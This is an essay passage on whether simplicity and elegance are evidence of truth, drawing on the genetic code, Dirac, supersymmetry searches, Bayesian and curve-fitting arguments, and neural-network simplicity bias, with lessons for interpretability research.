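No short argument leads from the fact that there are four bases to the real code. In that code, 61 of the 64 triplets stand for amino acids and the other three mean "stop". Most amino acids have between two and six triplets, and a few have only one. For half of the triplets, the third base makes no difference. In the other half, U and C in third place always mean the same thing, and A and G usually do. For example, UGU and UGC both stand for cysteine, but UGA means stop and UGG is the only triplet for tryptophan.

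In the 1960s, though, biologists noticed that similar triplets tend to stand for chemically similar amino acids, so a mutation or misreading often inserts the right amino acid or one close to it. *The Genetic Code Is One in a Million* (Freeland and Hurst, 1998) measured how unusual this is by comparing the real code with a million random ones.

To make a random code, Freeland and Hurst kept the real code's blocks of triplets and its three stop signals, and shuffled the twenty amino acids among the blocks. They then took every possible change of a single base and calculated the average of

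(p − p′)²,

where p and p′ are the "polar requirement" of the amino acid before and after the change, a number that reflects how it behaves towards water. A low average means that errors tend to do little chemical harm. When they counted all errors equally, 114 of the million random codes did better than the real one. They then weighted the errors by how often cells seem to make them when reading RNA. Misreadings are commonest at the third base of a triplet and rarest at the second, and they more often swap bases of similar shape. With these weights the real code scored 2.63, the random codes averaged 7.63, and only one of the million did better, with 2.61.

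"One in a million" is a rough figure. Freeland and Hurst warn that the data on misreading were limited. They also chose polar requirement because it had given the strongest result of four chemical properties in an earlier study, which makes the code look somewhat better than it otherwise would. The code is also not the best possible. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to shuffle twenty amino acids, so if one in a million is better, there are more than a trillion better codes. Still, the figure of 114 in a million doesn't depend on the weights, and it is very hard to explain by chance.

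The comma-free code would have given poor protection against errors. In the alphabetical version above, 80 of the 180 possible single-base changes to a meaningful triplet turn it into nonsense. In the real code, only 23 of 549 turn an amino acid's triplet into a stop signal. Having several triplets for one amino acid, which the theorists had taken for waste, is part of what makes errors harmless.

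How the code came to be this way is less certain. Crick (1968) suggested that early organisms used only a few amino acids, and that new ones replaced some of these when the change gave an advantage, until the code became fixed. If new amino acids usually took over triplets from similar ones, because this did the least damage to existing proteins, similar amino acids would have ended up with similar triplets even without selection between whole codes.

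### Crick's warning about Occam's razor

Crick concluded in his memoir *What Mad Pursuit* (1988) that Occam's razor is useful in the physical sciences but "can be a very dangerous implement in biology". In the extracts printed with *Francis Crick on the critical method in scientific research* (2012), he explains that organisms evolved rather than being designed, and that biologists find mechanisms that later mechanisms have modified. *The Happiness of Pursuit* (1988), a review in the Los Angeles Times, quotes his remark that a process which looks hopelessly complicated to a physicist may have been the simplest available, because nature could only build on what was already there.

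The double helix is an obvious counterexample. In *Elegance and beauty in scientific theories*, an interview recorded in 1993, Crick says that DNA is simple because it goes back nearly to the origin of life, when things had to be simple. He calls the machinery that copies it "baroque": it lays down a piece of RNA, adds DNA to the end, cuts the RNA out again and fills in the gap. But age can't be the whole explanation, because the genetic code is also extremely old and is not simple in the way that the double helix is. *Early Fixation of an Optimal Genetic Code* (Freeland, Knight and colleagues, 2000) places the code's origin before the last common ancestor of all living things.

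*Biology is simple* argues against Crick's approach and holds that biology needs more emphasis on simplicity. The history of the code partly supports this view. Starting at a fixed point and reading in threes is simpler than any procedure that depends on 44 forbidden triplets, and the 1956 note had mentioned it but set it aside. A preference for simplicity could have led researchers to the right reading rule, but not to the right table of triplets and amino acids. Crick advised relying on several kinds of experimental evidence, since any one result may mislead.

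His argument depends on selection, not on anything specific to living things, so it plausibly extends to neural networks. Training keeps changes to the weights that improve the outputs, whether or not they make the mechanism easier to describe. Whether training also tends to make networks simple is a separate question. A long list of partial rules inside a network may therefore have an order that researchers can see only by asking what the arrangement is good for. The backup components that take over when researchers disable part of a transformer might be an example. They look redundant in a diagram of the circuit, as the extra triplets do in a table of the code, and an explanation with as few parts as possible would leave them out.

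This example doesn't justify assuming that every messy arrangement has a hidden order, because a researcher with enough measures to choose from can make almost any arrangement look special. Freeland and Hurst partly guarded against this by comparing the code with a million alternatives. Researchers could test a supposed pattern in a network the same way, by shuffling the network's parts and counting how often the shuffled versions score as well as the original.

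## Symmetry and beauty in twentieth-century physics

Crick thought Occam's razor was dangerous in biology but useful in the physical sciences. The best evidence that a taste for elegance can lead to the truth comes from physics. In 1928 the British theorist Paul Dirac published an equation for the electron that he had found mainly by looking for a simple mathematical form. It implied a kind of matter that nobody had seen, and an experimenter found it four years later. Physicists with similar tastes have since been wrong about mirror symmetry, the lifetime of the proton and, so far, what the world's largest particle collider would find.

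### Dirac's equation and the positron

Dirac wanted an equation that obeyed both quantum mechanics and special relativity. In relativity, the energy E of a particle with mass m and momentum p satisfies

E² = p²c² + m²c⁴,

where c is the speed of light. In quantum mechanics, the energy determines how fast a particle's wave changes. Dirac wanted E itself in his equation rather than E², so that the wave at one moment would fix the wave at the next. He therefore looked for a square root of the whole formula:

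E = c(α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + α₃p₃) + βmc².

Squaring this gives back the first formula only if each of the four coefficients squares to 1 and the product of any two different coefficients changes sign when their order is reversed, so that α₁α₂ = −α₂α₁. Ordinary numbers can't meet these conditions, but square arrays of numbers with at least four rows can. The electron's wave must then have four parts instead of one.

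The four parts correspond to two directions of spin, each with positive or negative energy. Physicists had added the electron's spin to their theory by hand before the new equation. The equation also gave the right strength for the electron's magnetism and the right energy levels for hydrogen, as far as anyone could then measure. In Why Are We Here's *Examples of Beauty and Truth in Science*, the physicist Frank Wilczek says that an instinct for simplicity and beauty led Dirac to the equation, and that Dirac put off working out its consequences because he feared it might be wrong.

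The negative-energy states were a problem because electrons should have kept falling into them. Dirac suggested that other electrons already fill nearly all these states, and that an empty one would behave like a particle with positive charge. At first he took this particle to be the proton, although a proton is about 1,800 times as heavy as an electron. Electrons and protons were the only particles of matter then known, and he was reluctant to add another. Other theorists pointed out that the equation requires the particle to have the same mass as the electron, and in 1931 Dirac predicted a new particle, the anti-electron, now called the positron. Carl Anderson, who was not looking for it, found it among the tracks of cosmic rays in 1932. The episode supports using the symmetry of the equation as a guide over another kind of elegance, parsimony, which had favoured the proton.

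### Dirac on beauty and experiment

Dirac's most famous remark about beauty comes from *The Evolution of the Physicist's Picture of Nature* (1963), which tells how Erwin Schrödinger first wrote down a relativistic equation for the electron, found that it gave the wrong results for hydrogen, and dropped the work for some months. Schrödinger then published a rougher version that fit the hydrogen data. Dirac concluded that "beauty in one's equations" matters more than agreement with experiment, because a discrepancy may come from minor features that later work will clear up.

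The story doesn't support this moral very well. Schrödinger's first equation predicts a spread in hydrogen's second group of energy levels that is about 2.7 times too large. It leaves out spin, and including spin properly took a new equation, which Dirac himself found two years later. The experimental results were therefore good evidence against Schrödinger's equation as a theory of the electron, though it does describe particles without spin.

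By 1970, according to Fu's *Beauty Leads to Truth*, Dirac was making the stronger claim that a mathematically beautiful theory is more likely to be correct than an ugly one that fits some of the data. He had already used beauty to decide whether to believe quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons that physicists completed in the late 1940s. The theory gets rid of infinite quantities by subtracting them, and Dirac told a colleague in 1950 that he might have thought the new ideas correct "if they had not been so ugly". In a 1963 essay he admitted that the theory agrees with experiment to many significant figures. Physicists still use it, and they now have a better justification for the subtractions.

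Dirac also makes a forecast based on taste in the essay. He thought it a safe guess that physicists would one day derive Planck's constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects, from the electron's charge and the speed of light. He favored this over deriving the charge because the latter would involve a square root, and he held that square roots do not occur in basic equations. More than sixty years later, nobody has derived either constant this way.

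### General relativity

Einstein's theories of relativity are the other standard example of elegance leading to the truth. *Why We Believe in the Einstein Theory* (Dirac, 1980) describes his bold step in special relativity as treating all steadily moving observers symmetrically. General relativity, completed in 1915, extended this symmetry to observers in any kind of motion and explained gravity as the curvature of space and time. It immediately accounted for an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, and it predicted how far the Sun would bend starlight, which astronomers roughly confirmed in 1919. *Lost in Math?* (Butterfield, 2019) cites a later test using a binary pulsar, a pair of collapsed stars orbiting each other, which confirmed the theory for gravitational fields 10,000 times stronger than those in the solar system tests.

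Sabine Hossenfelder, a theoretical physicist and prominent critic of appeals to beauty, argues in Erraticus' *In Physics, Beauty Doesn't Equal Truth* that Einstein and Dirac succeeded by removing contradictions between existing theories, whatever part beauty played in motivating them. This describes the problems they started from well, but physicists can rarely tell from a contradiction alone how to remove it. Gunnar Nordström's 1913 theory also reconciled gravity with special relativity. It described the gravitational field by one number at each point, where Einstein's theory needs ten, so by that count it was simpler. It also implied that the Sun does not bend light and that Mercury's orbit drifts in the wrong direction. Observation decided between the two theories, regardless of which one people found more beautiful.

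### Left and right

Until 1956 nearly all physicists assumed that the laws of nature do not distinguish left from right, so that the mirror image of any possible process is also possible. They called this symmetry parity. That year Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang pointed out that there was good evidence for parity in electromagnetism and the strong force, which holds nuclei together, but none in the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity.

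Chien-Shiung Wu and colleagues tested parity conservation with cobalt-60, whose nuclei emit electrons as they decay. They cooled the cobalt to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero and used a magnetic field to line up the spins of the nuclei. A mirror at right angles to the spin axis reverses the direction of an electron travelling along the axis, but leaves the spin direction unchanged. If parity held, equal numbers of electrons would therefore go in each direction along the axis. Wu and colleagues found that more electrons went opposite to the spin. The excess switched direction when they reversed the field, and disappeared as the cobalt warmed up and the spins lost their alignment.

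Wolfgang Pauli, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, had been ready to bet a large sum that the weak force would obey mirror symmetry, known as parity. When experiments showed that it did not, many physicists fell back on a combined symmetry, which takes the mirror image and also swaps particles for antiparticles. An experiment in 1964 showed that the weak force violates this as well. Physicists had good reason to believe in parity for the forces on which they had tested it, but they were wrong to extend it to another force without a test. A researcher might make a similar mistake by assuming that a circuit found with one set of prompts explains a network's behaviour on others.

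The next episode is better evidence for elegance. In 1957 and 1958 George Sudarshan and Robert Marshak, and then Richard Feynman and Murray Gell-Mann, proposed a single law for the weak force in which only left-handed particles and right-handed antiparticles take part. Several published experiments contradicted it. The theorists suggested that these experiments were wrong, and later measurements showed that they were. The theorists were right to prefer an elegant theory to some of the data, but they also had a good deal of evidence for it, because the law covered many different weak processes.

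### One symmetry for three forces

The Standard Model, the current theory of particles and of every force except gravity, combines three separate symmetries. In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow showed that all three fit inside a single larger one, called SU(5). Matter comes in families of 15 basic particles, counting each variety of quark and each handedness separately, and each family fits exactly into one group of five and one of ten. Their theory also explains why the charges of the proton and the electron cancel exactly, which looks like a coincidence in the Standard Model alone.

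Putting quarks in the same groups as electrons lets one turn into the other, so protons should eventually decay, for example into a positron and a neutral pion. The proton's lifetime is proportional to the fourth power of the mass of the heavy particles that cause the decay. In unified theories, the relevant energies are 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ GeV (a proton's mass is equivalent to about 1 GeV). No accelerator can reach these energies, as Liu (2025) notes in *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton*. Early calculations for the minimal SU(5) theory gave a lifetime of about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ years.

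The universe is only about 10¹⁰ years old, so experimenters watch a large number of protons at once. By the mid-1980s they had ruled out the minimal theory. The most sensitive detector is now Super-Kamiokande, a tank of 50,000 tons of water under a mountain in Japan. *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0π0 and p → μ+π0π0* (Abe, 2026) covers an exposure of 0.401 megaton-years, the same as watching 401,000 tons of water for a year. A ton of water contains about 3.3 × 10²⁹ protons, so if the proton's lifetime were 10³¹ years, about 13,000 protons would have decayed in that exposure. *Search for proton decay via e+π0 mode* (Shiozawa, 2025) reports that no event in the detector's data matches a decay into a positron and a neutral pion. The lifetime for that decay must be more than 10³⁴ years, at least a thousand times the longest early prediction.

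*Search for neutron decay into an antineutrino and a neutral kaon* also found no evidence of a decay that some unified theories predict. It puts the neutron's lifetime for that decay above 7.8 × 10³² years.

These limits don't rule out unification, since more complicated versions predict proton lifetimes of 10³⁴ or 10³⁵ years. Unification also keeps some of its original appeal. As Baer, Barger and Zhang (2026) point out in *pMSSM versus complete models and the excellent prospects for top-squark discovery*, a larger symmetry called SO(10) fits exactly 16 particles in one group, the 15 in each family plus another neutrino that would help explain why neutrinos have mass. But the minimal theory was the neatest, and physicists could rule it out quickly because it left so little to adjust.

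### Naturalness and the Large Hadron Collider

Physicists call a theory natural if its basic numbers, expressed without units, are close to 1. Hossenfelder (2018), in *Screams for Explanation*, distinguishes this from a weaker version that allows a very small number if a symmetry explains it. Butterfield gives an example of a theory that fails the test, in which a quantity p is the difference between q, which is 1,000,000.000001, and r, which is 1,000,000. Then p is 0.000001, and raising q by one part in a trillion doubles it. Unless something connects q and r, their close match looks like a coincidence, and physicists call the theory fine-tuned.

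The Higgs boson, which experimenters at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) discovered in 2012, presents the same problem. Its mass is 125 GeV, but the estimated contribution from quantum effects is about 10¹⁴ times larger. Theorists can subtract another term from this contribution to get the measured mass, but the two terms then have to agree in their first fourteen digits and differ in the fifteenth.

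Supersymmetry was the most popular way to avoid this. It gives every known particle a partner whose spin differs by half a unit, and the partner's contribution to the Higgs mass cancels the particle's own. The cancellation is less complete the heavier the partners are, so in a natural theory they cannot be much heavier than the Higgs. Adding partners also changes how the strengths of the three forces vary with energy. In the Standard Model, the three strengths are nearly equal at one very high energy. With partners of moderate mass, they become equal within measurement error, as they should if the three forces come from a single symmetry.

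Supersymmetry is elegant in being symmetric and unifying, but it is not parsimonious. It gives each known kind of particle a partner, roughly doubling the number of kinds. Its simplest realistic version also adds more than 100 adjustable parameters, mostly because the partners must have different masses from the known particles.

In 2001 the theorist Gordon Kane wrote that the partners' masses could not be "very much larger than the Z-boson mass", which is 91 GeV, if the approach was valid. Sekmen (2025), in *Supersymmetry searches in CMS Run 2*, recalls that the team at CMS, one of the collider's two largest detectors, had high expectations when the first data arrived. Neither CMS nor ATLAS, the other large detector, has found any partner. Greco (2026), in *Searches for strong production of supersymmetric particles with the ATLAS detector*, gives lower limits of 1,230 GeV for the partner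 of the top quark and 2,250 GeV for the partner of the gluon, the particle that carries the strong force. These limits are about 13 and 25 times the Z boson's mass.

The limits depend on assumptions about the other partners. The figure for the top quark's partner assumes the lightest partner has no mass. The limit for the gluon's partner falls to about 1,200 GeV if the lightest partner is nearly as heavy, according to *LHC Run-3, Dark Matter and Supersymmetric Spectra in the Supersymmetric Pati-Salam Model* (2026). For the partners of the Higgs, which matter most for naturalness, one CMS search set a limit of only 210 GeV. Experimenters also have more data to analyse. CERN's *Final collisions, new horizons* reports that the collider ended its last run in its present form on 14 June 2026. By then it had delivered to each large detector almost four times as much data as ATLAS used for its limit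 on the top quark's partner.

### Hossenfelder's case against beauty

Hossenfelder's main objection to naturalness is that it relies on probabilities nobody can supply. To call a match in fourteen digits unlikely, one has to assume which values the numbers could have taken and how likely each was. Physicists usually assume that values are spread fairly evenly over a range of about 1, and conclude that a typical number is about 1. Someone who assumed a spread of 10⁻¹⁴ would conclude that differences of 10⁻¹⁴ are typical. Physicists can observe only one set of laws of nature, so they can't learn from observation which assumption is right.

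She compares this with an old argument against Copernicus. Tycho rejected a moving Earth partly because the stars would have to be enormously farther away than the planets, and Butterfield quotes his plea for "some decent proportion". Tycho had no evidence about how far away stars usually are and assumed that their distances should resemble those between the planets.

Her other argument is based on the record of predictions from naturalness. She counts one success, the charm quark, which theorists proposed in 1970 and experimenters found in 1974. In two other cases, physicists recognised a problem of naturalness only after they had found the particle that solved it. She also counts three failures, including the Higgs mass and the energy of empty space, which is far smaller than natural theories would suggest. She adds that when experiments find nothing, theorists adjust their theories and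 carry on, and that forty years of work on beautiful ideas have cost billions of dollars without a major breakthrough in the foundations of physics.

The objection about probability is convincing against anyone who claims to know that a fine-tuned theory is improbable. The record is harder to interpret, because it includes only six cases and physicists might have done no better by following other preferences.

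### The replies

*Which fine-tuning arguments are fine?* (2009) found physicists calling naturalness an "aesthetic criterion" and a "question of aesthetics", but some defenders deny that it has much to do with beauty. *Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics* (2019) argues that it rests on the autonomy of scales, the principle that what happens at everyday energies should not depend sensitively on what happens at very high ones. Physics has relied on a similar principle with great success. For example, physicists can calculate the Moon's orbit without knowing about its electrons. Hossenfelder replies that this kind of independence holds whether or not a theory is natural. Naturalness concerns what would happen if the constants of nature were different, and nobody can change them to test this.

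Butterfield agrees with much of Hossenfelder's criticism but thinks she makes physicists sound more naive than they are. In his view, most of them treat beauty as a fallible guide shaped by past successes, and natural theories seemed to them the reasonable ones to test first. Hossenfelder herself grants that it was worth trying the assumption that deeper theories would be beautiful in the same ways as current ones. Natural supersymmetry was also easier to test because it predicted new particles within reach, whereas in a fine-tuned theory they could appear at almost any energy. And the LHC was worth building anyway, because without the Higgs or something like it the Standard Model gave probabilities greater than 1. These are good reasons for running the searches, but they don't justify how confident some physicists were that the searches would succeed.

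The Standard Model is the best counterexample to the claim that beauty has misled physics in general. Its forces follow from a symmetry requirement, that certain changes to the mathematical description can be made independently at every point in space and time without altering anything observable. In the 1960s theorists used this requirement to combine electromagnetism with the weak force. Together with measurements of the forces' strengths, their theory predicted two new particles, the W and the Z, with masses of roughly 80 and 90 GeV, and experimenters at CERN found them in 1983. People remember such successes more readily than failures, but this one underlies most of particle physics. The symmetry also severely restricted the possible forces, whereas supersymmetry did not fix the masses of the partner particles it predicted, so theorists could raise those masses after each search that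 found nothing.

Baer and colleagues argue that natural supersymmetry is still viable, and that physicists have been measuring naturalness badly. In supersymmetric theories, half the square of the Z's mass is a sum of several terms, some positive and some negative. Their measure is

Δ = (size of the largest term) / (m_Z²/2),

where m_Z is the mass of the Z. They count a theory as natural if Δ is below about 30, which means that the square root of the largest term is no more than about four times the Z's mass. A CMS analysis that Sekmen describes uses the same measure with a cut-off of 200, which allows ten times the Z's mass. The choice of cut-off is a matter of judgement, which supports Hossenfelder's complaint that the idea is poorly defined.

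With their stricter cut-off, Baer and colleagues expect the top quark's partner to have a mass between about 1,000 and 2,000 GeV. They say it would have been surprising if the LHC had found supersymmetry by 2018, although Kane and many others had expected it to. The 125 GeV Higgs gives some independent support for heavy partners. According to *Rare and Experimentally Challenging Supersymmetry Signatures* (2026), it generally requires the top quark's partners to be above about 1,000 GeV in the simplest supersymmetric theory, and above about 5,000 GeV unless they mix strongly with each other. The new prediction is also testable. The upgraded collider, due to start in 2030, should be able to detect the top quark's partner at almost any mass up to 2,000 GeV. If it finds nothing, very little of what Baer and colleagues count as natural supersymmetry will be left.

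## Why simplicity or beauty might indicate truth

Dirac's equation and supersymmetry both had admirers who trusted their elegance, but so far only the equation has turned out to describe nature. More examples on either side won't show that elegance is evidence unless there is some reason why an elegant theory should be more likely to be true. Ivanova notes in *Aesthetic Values in Science* that scientists often treat aesthetic merits as signs of truth as well as of usefulness. One defence of treating them as signs of truth is that scientists have learned their taste from theories that worked. The other defences apply only to simplicity, and come from probability theory and the statistics of fitting curves to data.

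### Learning taste from success

McAllister argues that scientists form their tastes by aesthetic induction, in which a community gives each feature of its theories an aesthetic weight in proportion to how well the theories with that feature have done. If theories that people can picture make good predictions for fifty years while abstract ones mostly fail, scientists will come to find picturable theories beautiful and will favour new theories like them. Kuipers, in *Beauty, a Road to the Truth?*, repeats McAllister's comparison with architecture. The Washington Monument of 1884 is a marble obelisk in the ancient Egyptian style. The Eiffel Tower, completed five years later, looked like nothing before it, and people came to admire iron structures as they discovered how useful iron was.

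Taste formed in this way lags behind the evidence, which would explain why Kepler's ellipse repelled astronomers at first but not later. It could still be a guide to truth. If some feature of theories does correlate with success, McAllister argues, a community that keeps adjusting its taste is at least as likely to find it as a community that uses any other method. If no feature does, the community will prefer whatever features recent successful theories shared, until the correlation fails. Einstein and others seem to have thought that physicists had already found a feature that correlates with success, but McAllister doesn't think the evidence supports them.

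He also rejects the idea that symmetrical phenomena call for symmetrical theories. A true theory of snowflakes would include the fact that they have six-fold symmetry, but the theory itself wouldn't need to have that symmetry. Similarly, a network that gives the same answer for a + b and b + a might still process its two inputs with different components, and a correct explanation would then have to treat the inputs differently.

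Kuipers defends aesthetic induction by dividing it into two parts. The first part is a change in feeling. In experiments on what psychologists call the mere-exposure effect, people tend to like music, paintings and Chinese characters more after repeated exposure, though they often tire of them eventually. Kuipers suggests that variety and success would delay the boredom, but he knew of no experiment that had tested either. The second part is an ordinary inference that a feature of past successes will probably be a feature of future ones.

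Kuipers then asks what a beautiful feature could contribute. On his definition, one theory is closer to the truth than another if it allows more of what is really possible and less of what isn't. If the truth has a certain feature, a theory that shares it has an advantage over one that lacks it, much as if it had explained one more established regularity. But Kuipers accepts that scientists can establish that the truth has a feature less reliably than they can establish an explanatory success. His defence is also less reassuring than he intends, because the mere-exposure effect makes people like even things that have had no success. Researchers could grow fond of a style of explanation just because they keep meeting it.

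Some aesthetic preferences don't seem to change when the methods they disfavour succeed. Mathematicians have proved important results for centuries by splitting a problem into cases and checking each one, yet G. H. Hardy wrote that a real mathematician tends to despise the method. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases and proved that four colours are enough for any map. People still cite their proof as the standard example of ugly mathematics. If McAllister is right, such proofs should have become more attractive as they succeeded. This may be because some likes and dislikes are partly innate, like the taste for sweetness, and can change only within limits. A liking for simplicity might be one of these. In that case scientists didn't learn it from successful theories, and the success of those theories isn't evidence that the preference is a reliable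 guide to truth.

Even where taste does follow success, people's liking for symmetrical theories doesn't by itself show that the next one will be right. That prediction needs separate support from a record of how symmetrical and other theories have done.

Fu offers a more cautious version, in which "beauty leads to truth" means only that inconsistent theories can't be true. Historically, inconsistent theories have been less successful than the consistent ones that replaced them. This version is easier to accept, but it doesn't help researchers choose between a one-sentence explanation of a network and a long list of partial rules, because both are consistent.

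Mechanistic interpretability has had very few successes from which to learn whether neat explanations are more likely to be true. Suppose researchers had thoroughly tested ten explanations, and four of the five neat ones held up but only two of the five messy ones did. If neatness made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in favour of the neat ones about 26% of the time. The real record is probably less informative than this example, because researchers often choose small networks and simple tasks where they expect to find something neat, and they have less reason to publish a messy account.

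A young field can borrow its taste in theories from older ones, but scientists in those fields have different tastes. Kuipers contrasts the physicist Steven Weinberg, who admired theories whose consequences seem inevitable, with the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who took most pleasure in diversity, irregularity and unrepeatable events. Interpretability researchers are trying to find out whether a trained network is more like a physical law or an evolved organism.

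### Sharp predictions and prior preferences

The Bayesian argument doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Bayes's rule describes how an observation D should change the odds between two hypotheses, A and B:

odds after D = odds before D × P(D | A) / P(D | B).

P(D | A) is the probability of the observation D if hypothesis A is true. Under any hypothesis, the probabilities of all the possible outcomes must add up to 1, so a hypothesis that could fit many outcomes can't make each of them highly probable.

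Suppose a researcher sorts a network's inputs into ten kinds and plans to disable one component. If explanation A is right, she thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the errors will be mostly in the third kind, with the other 0.1 spread evenly over the other nine. Explanation B has an adjustable weight for each kind of input and could fit any of the ten results equally well, so each has a probability of 0.1. Errors mostly in the third kind would multiply the odds in favour of A by 0.9/0.1, or 9, while errors mostly in any other kind would multiply the odds in favour of B by 9. Three independent tests like this that all favoured A would multiply its odds by 729.

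William Jefferys and James Berger did a calculation of this kind with real data in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis* (1992). General relativity implied that Mercury's orbit should drift by an extra 42.9 arcseconds a century, and the measured figure they used was 41.6, with an uncertainty of 2. They compared general relativity with a version of Newton's theory that could be adjusted to fit drifts of about 50 arcseconds in either direction. The measurement favoured general relativity by a factor of about 29, even though the adjustable theory could have matched it exactly.

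A hypothesis gains more from a correct prediction when the prediction is sharp, regardless of the hypothesis's length. A list of 200 rules with fixed weights makes definite predictions, so it would gain as much from a correct one as a short hypothesis that predicts equally sharply. A one-sentence explanation with a vague term in it might gain nothing. Elegant explanations often have few adjustable parts, so they often benefit from this effect, but a researcher can work out how much a particular explanation benefits instead of assuming that it does.

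A bare prior in favour of simplicity is different. The researcher might have started with odds of 9 to 1 on A because A was simpler. Without disabling anything, she would then have had the same odds that the successful test gave her, and she would have counted that advantage in A's favour whatever the test showed. Bayes's rule doesn't supply the starting odds, so someone who holds, as Swinburne does, that simplicity is evidence in itself has to defend them separately.

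Probability theory is sometimes used to defend a preference for simplicity, but it supports only a weak one. There are infinitely many possible hypotheses but only a limited number of any given length, and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so hypotheses must eventually become improbable as they get longer. But this decline can begin at any length. Someone could give a ten-page explanation a higher prior than any one-sentence explanation without breaking a rule of probability.

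Even a strong prior loses its influence as tests accumulate. If the prior halves with every extra bit needed to write an explanation down, the explanation with the shorter total description is more probable, as in the earlier comparison of a sentence that predicts 90% of a network's answers with a list that predicts 99%. The list can be longer than the sentence and still be more probable, by a margin that grows in proportion to the number of inputs. On a million inputs, that margin could be about 48,500 characters, or roughly twenty pages. Running a network on more inputs is usually easy, so a general prior for simplicity matters mainly early in testing.

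### Fitting curves

Karl Popper saw a problem with giving simple laws a higher prior. Every straight line counts as a parabola if the squared term is allowed to be zero, so the claim that the true curve is a line can't be more probable than the claim that it is a parabola in this wide sense. One can instead compare lines only with curves that bend, but favoring lines then requires a reason to think that the squared term is especially likely to be zero.

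Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober avoid the problem in a 1994 paper, *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions*. They ask which family of curves will predict new data best, which is a different matter from which is true. A parabola always fits the existing points at least as well as a line, because it has an extra number to adjust. Some of that improvement comes from fitting the random errors in the data, which won't recur. A theorem of the statistician Hirotugu Akaike estimates how much to subtract:

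estimated predictive accuracy = (1/N) × [log L − k].

Here N is the number of data points, L is the probability that the best-fitting curve in the family gives to the data, log is the natural logarithm, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. Each extra parameter must raise log L by more than 1 to be worth including. If the errors in the data are normally distributed with a known variance σ², each extra parameter must therefore reduce the sum of squared errors by more than 2σ².

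Suppose that the true curve is a parabola that bends only slightly. The best possible line has an average squared error 0.01 larger than the true curve's, and the random errors have a variance of 1. A line has two parameters and a parabola three, and estimating each parameter from N points adds 1/N to the expected squared error of a new prediction at the same positions. With 20 points, the expected error is 1.11 for the line and 1.15 for the parabola, so the line predicts better although it is false. With 1,000 points, it is 1.012 for the line and 1.003 for the parabola. The parabola predicts better when there are more than 100 points.

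So a formula with fewer parameters predicts better when data are scarce or noisy and the effect it leaves out is small. This is a reason to prefer a simple formula then, without appealing to beauty. But it is not a reason to believe the formula is true, and in the example we know it is false.

The argument is also weaker for neural networks than for most other subjects. A network normally produces the same activations for the same input, so there is no measurement error to fit by accident, and the scatter around a researcher's formula is whatever the formula leaves out. A formula fitted to a neuron's activations on 50 prompts can still fit accidents of those prompts, and Akaike's penalty is then a sensible precaution. With a million prompts, the penalty is negligible. It also offers no protection if the new prompts differ in kind from the old ones, because the theorem assumes that old and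 new data come from the same source.

Counting parameters can also mislead. The formula sin(ax) has only one parameter, a, but if a positive result means yes and a negative result means no, adjusting a can reproduce any pattern of answers at a suitably chosen set of points, however many there are. Akaike's estimate doesn't hold for a formula like this.

### Parsimony and its background assumptions

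In *Let's Razor Ockham's Razor* (1990), Sober argued that there is no general reason why a hypothesis with fewer entities or causes should be more plausible. Parsimony is evidence only when something about the subject makes it so, and a scientist who appeals to parsimony is making an assumption about the subject, whether or not she states it.

His main examples come from evolutionary biology. To work out which species are most closely related, biologists often choose the family tree that needs the fewest evolutionary changes. In 1978 Joseph Felsenstein showed that this method can choose the wrong tree. Suppose that species A and B are each other's closest relatives, as are C and D, but A and C have evolved much faster. Each feature has two possible states, and its probability of changing is 0.4 on the branches leading to A and to C, and 0.05 on every other branch. About 14% of features will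 then put A and C in one state and B and D in the other, while only about 4% will correctly group A with B and C with D. The tree with the fewest changes therefore pairs A with C, and collecting more features makes the biologist more confident in the wrong tree. The method does work if change is rare and happens at a similar rate on every branch.

Of these arguments, Sober's seems the most useful for interpretability, because it replaces a general question about simplicity with one researchers can investigate, namely whether training produces simple networks, and in what sense of "simple".

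There is good evidence that neural network training favours simple functions, meaning simple relations between inputs and outputs. In *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (2019), Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis studied small networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. These networks have 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If all of them were equally likely, setting the weights at random ten billion times would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. In fact some functions came up repeatedly, and their lists of 128 outputs compress well. In *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost* (2021), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that the usual training method tends to reach particular functions about as often as one would by drawing weights at random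 and keeping only the networks that fit the training data.

The bias can be strong enough to do harm. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues trained networks on pictures that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle. Either part was enough to give the right answer. The networks relied on the digit, which is easier to recognise, and ignored the photograph almost completely.

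Other results show limits to neural networks' bias towards simple functions. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave 50,000 training images random labels, and standard networks still learned every label. No short rule connects such images to their labels, so networks can learn something complicated when fitting the data requires it. Much of what language models learn is like this to some degree. For example, no rule determines which city is the capital of which country. *Neural Redshift* (2024), by Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, found that the bias also depends on design choices, such as the function that each neuron applies to its weighted sum, and that some choices produce networks that favour complicated functions.

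### Simple functions and complicated mechanisms

All of these experiments measure the simplicity of the function a network computes. Interpretability researchers want to know how the network computes it, and a simple function can have a complicated mechanism. For example, a network that answers "yes" to every input computes one of the simplest possible functions, but it could do so by summing the outputs of a hundred partial rules whose total is always positive.

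Arithmetic has less artificial examples. Robinson (2005), in *Toward an Optimal Algorithm for Matrix Multiplication*, describes a shortcut that Carl Friedrich Gauss noticed for multiplying the complex numbers a + bi and c + di. The answer is

(ac − bd) + (bc + ad)i,

which seems to need four multiplications. Gauss needed only three, ac, bd and (a + b)(c + d), because subtracting the first two from the third leaves bc + ad. Both methods compute the same function exactly. A researcher who assumed that a network must use the neater formula would look for four products, and might find three quantities of which one has no obvious meaning.

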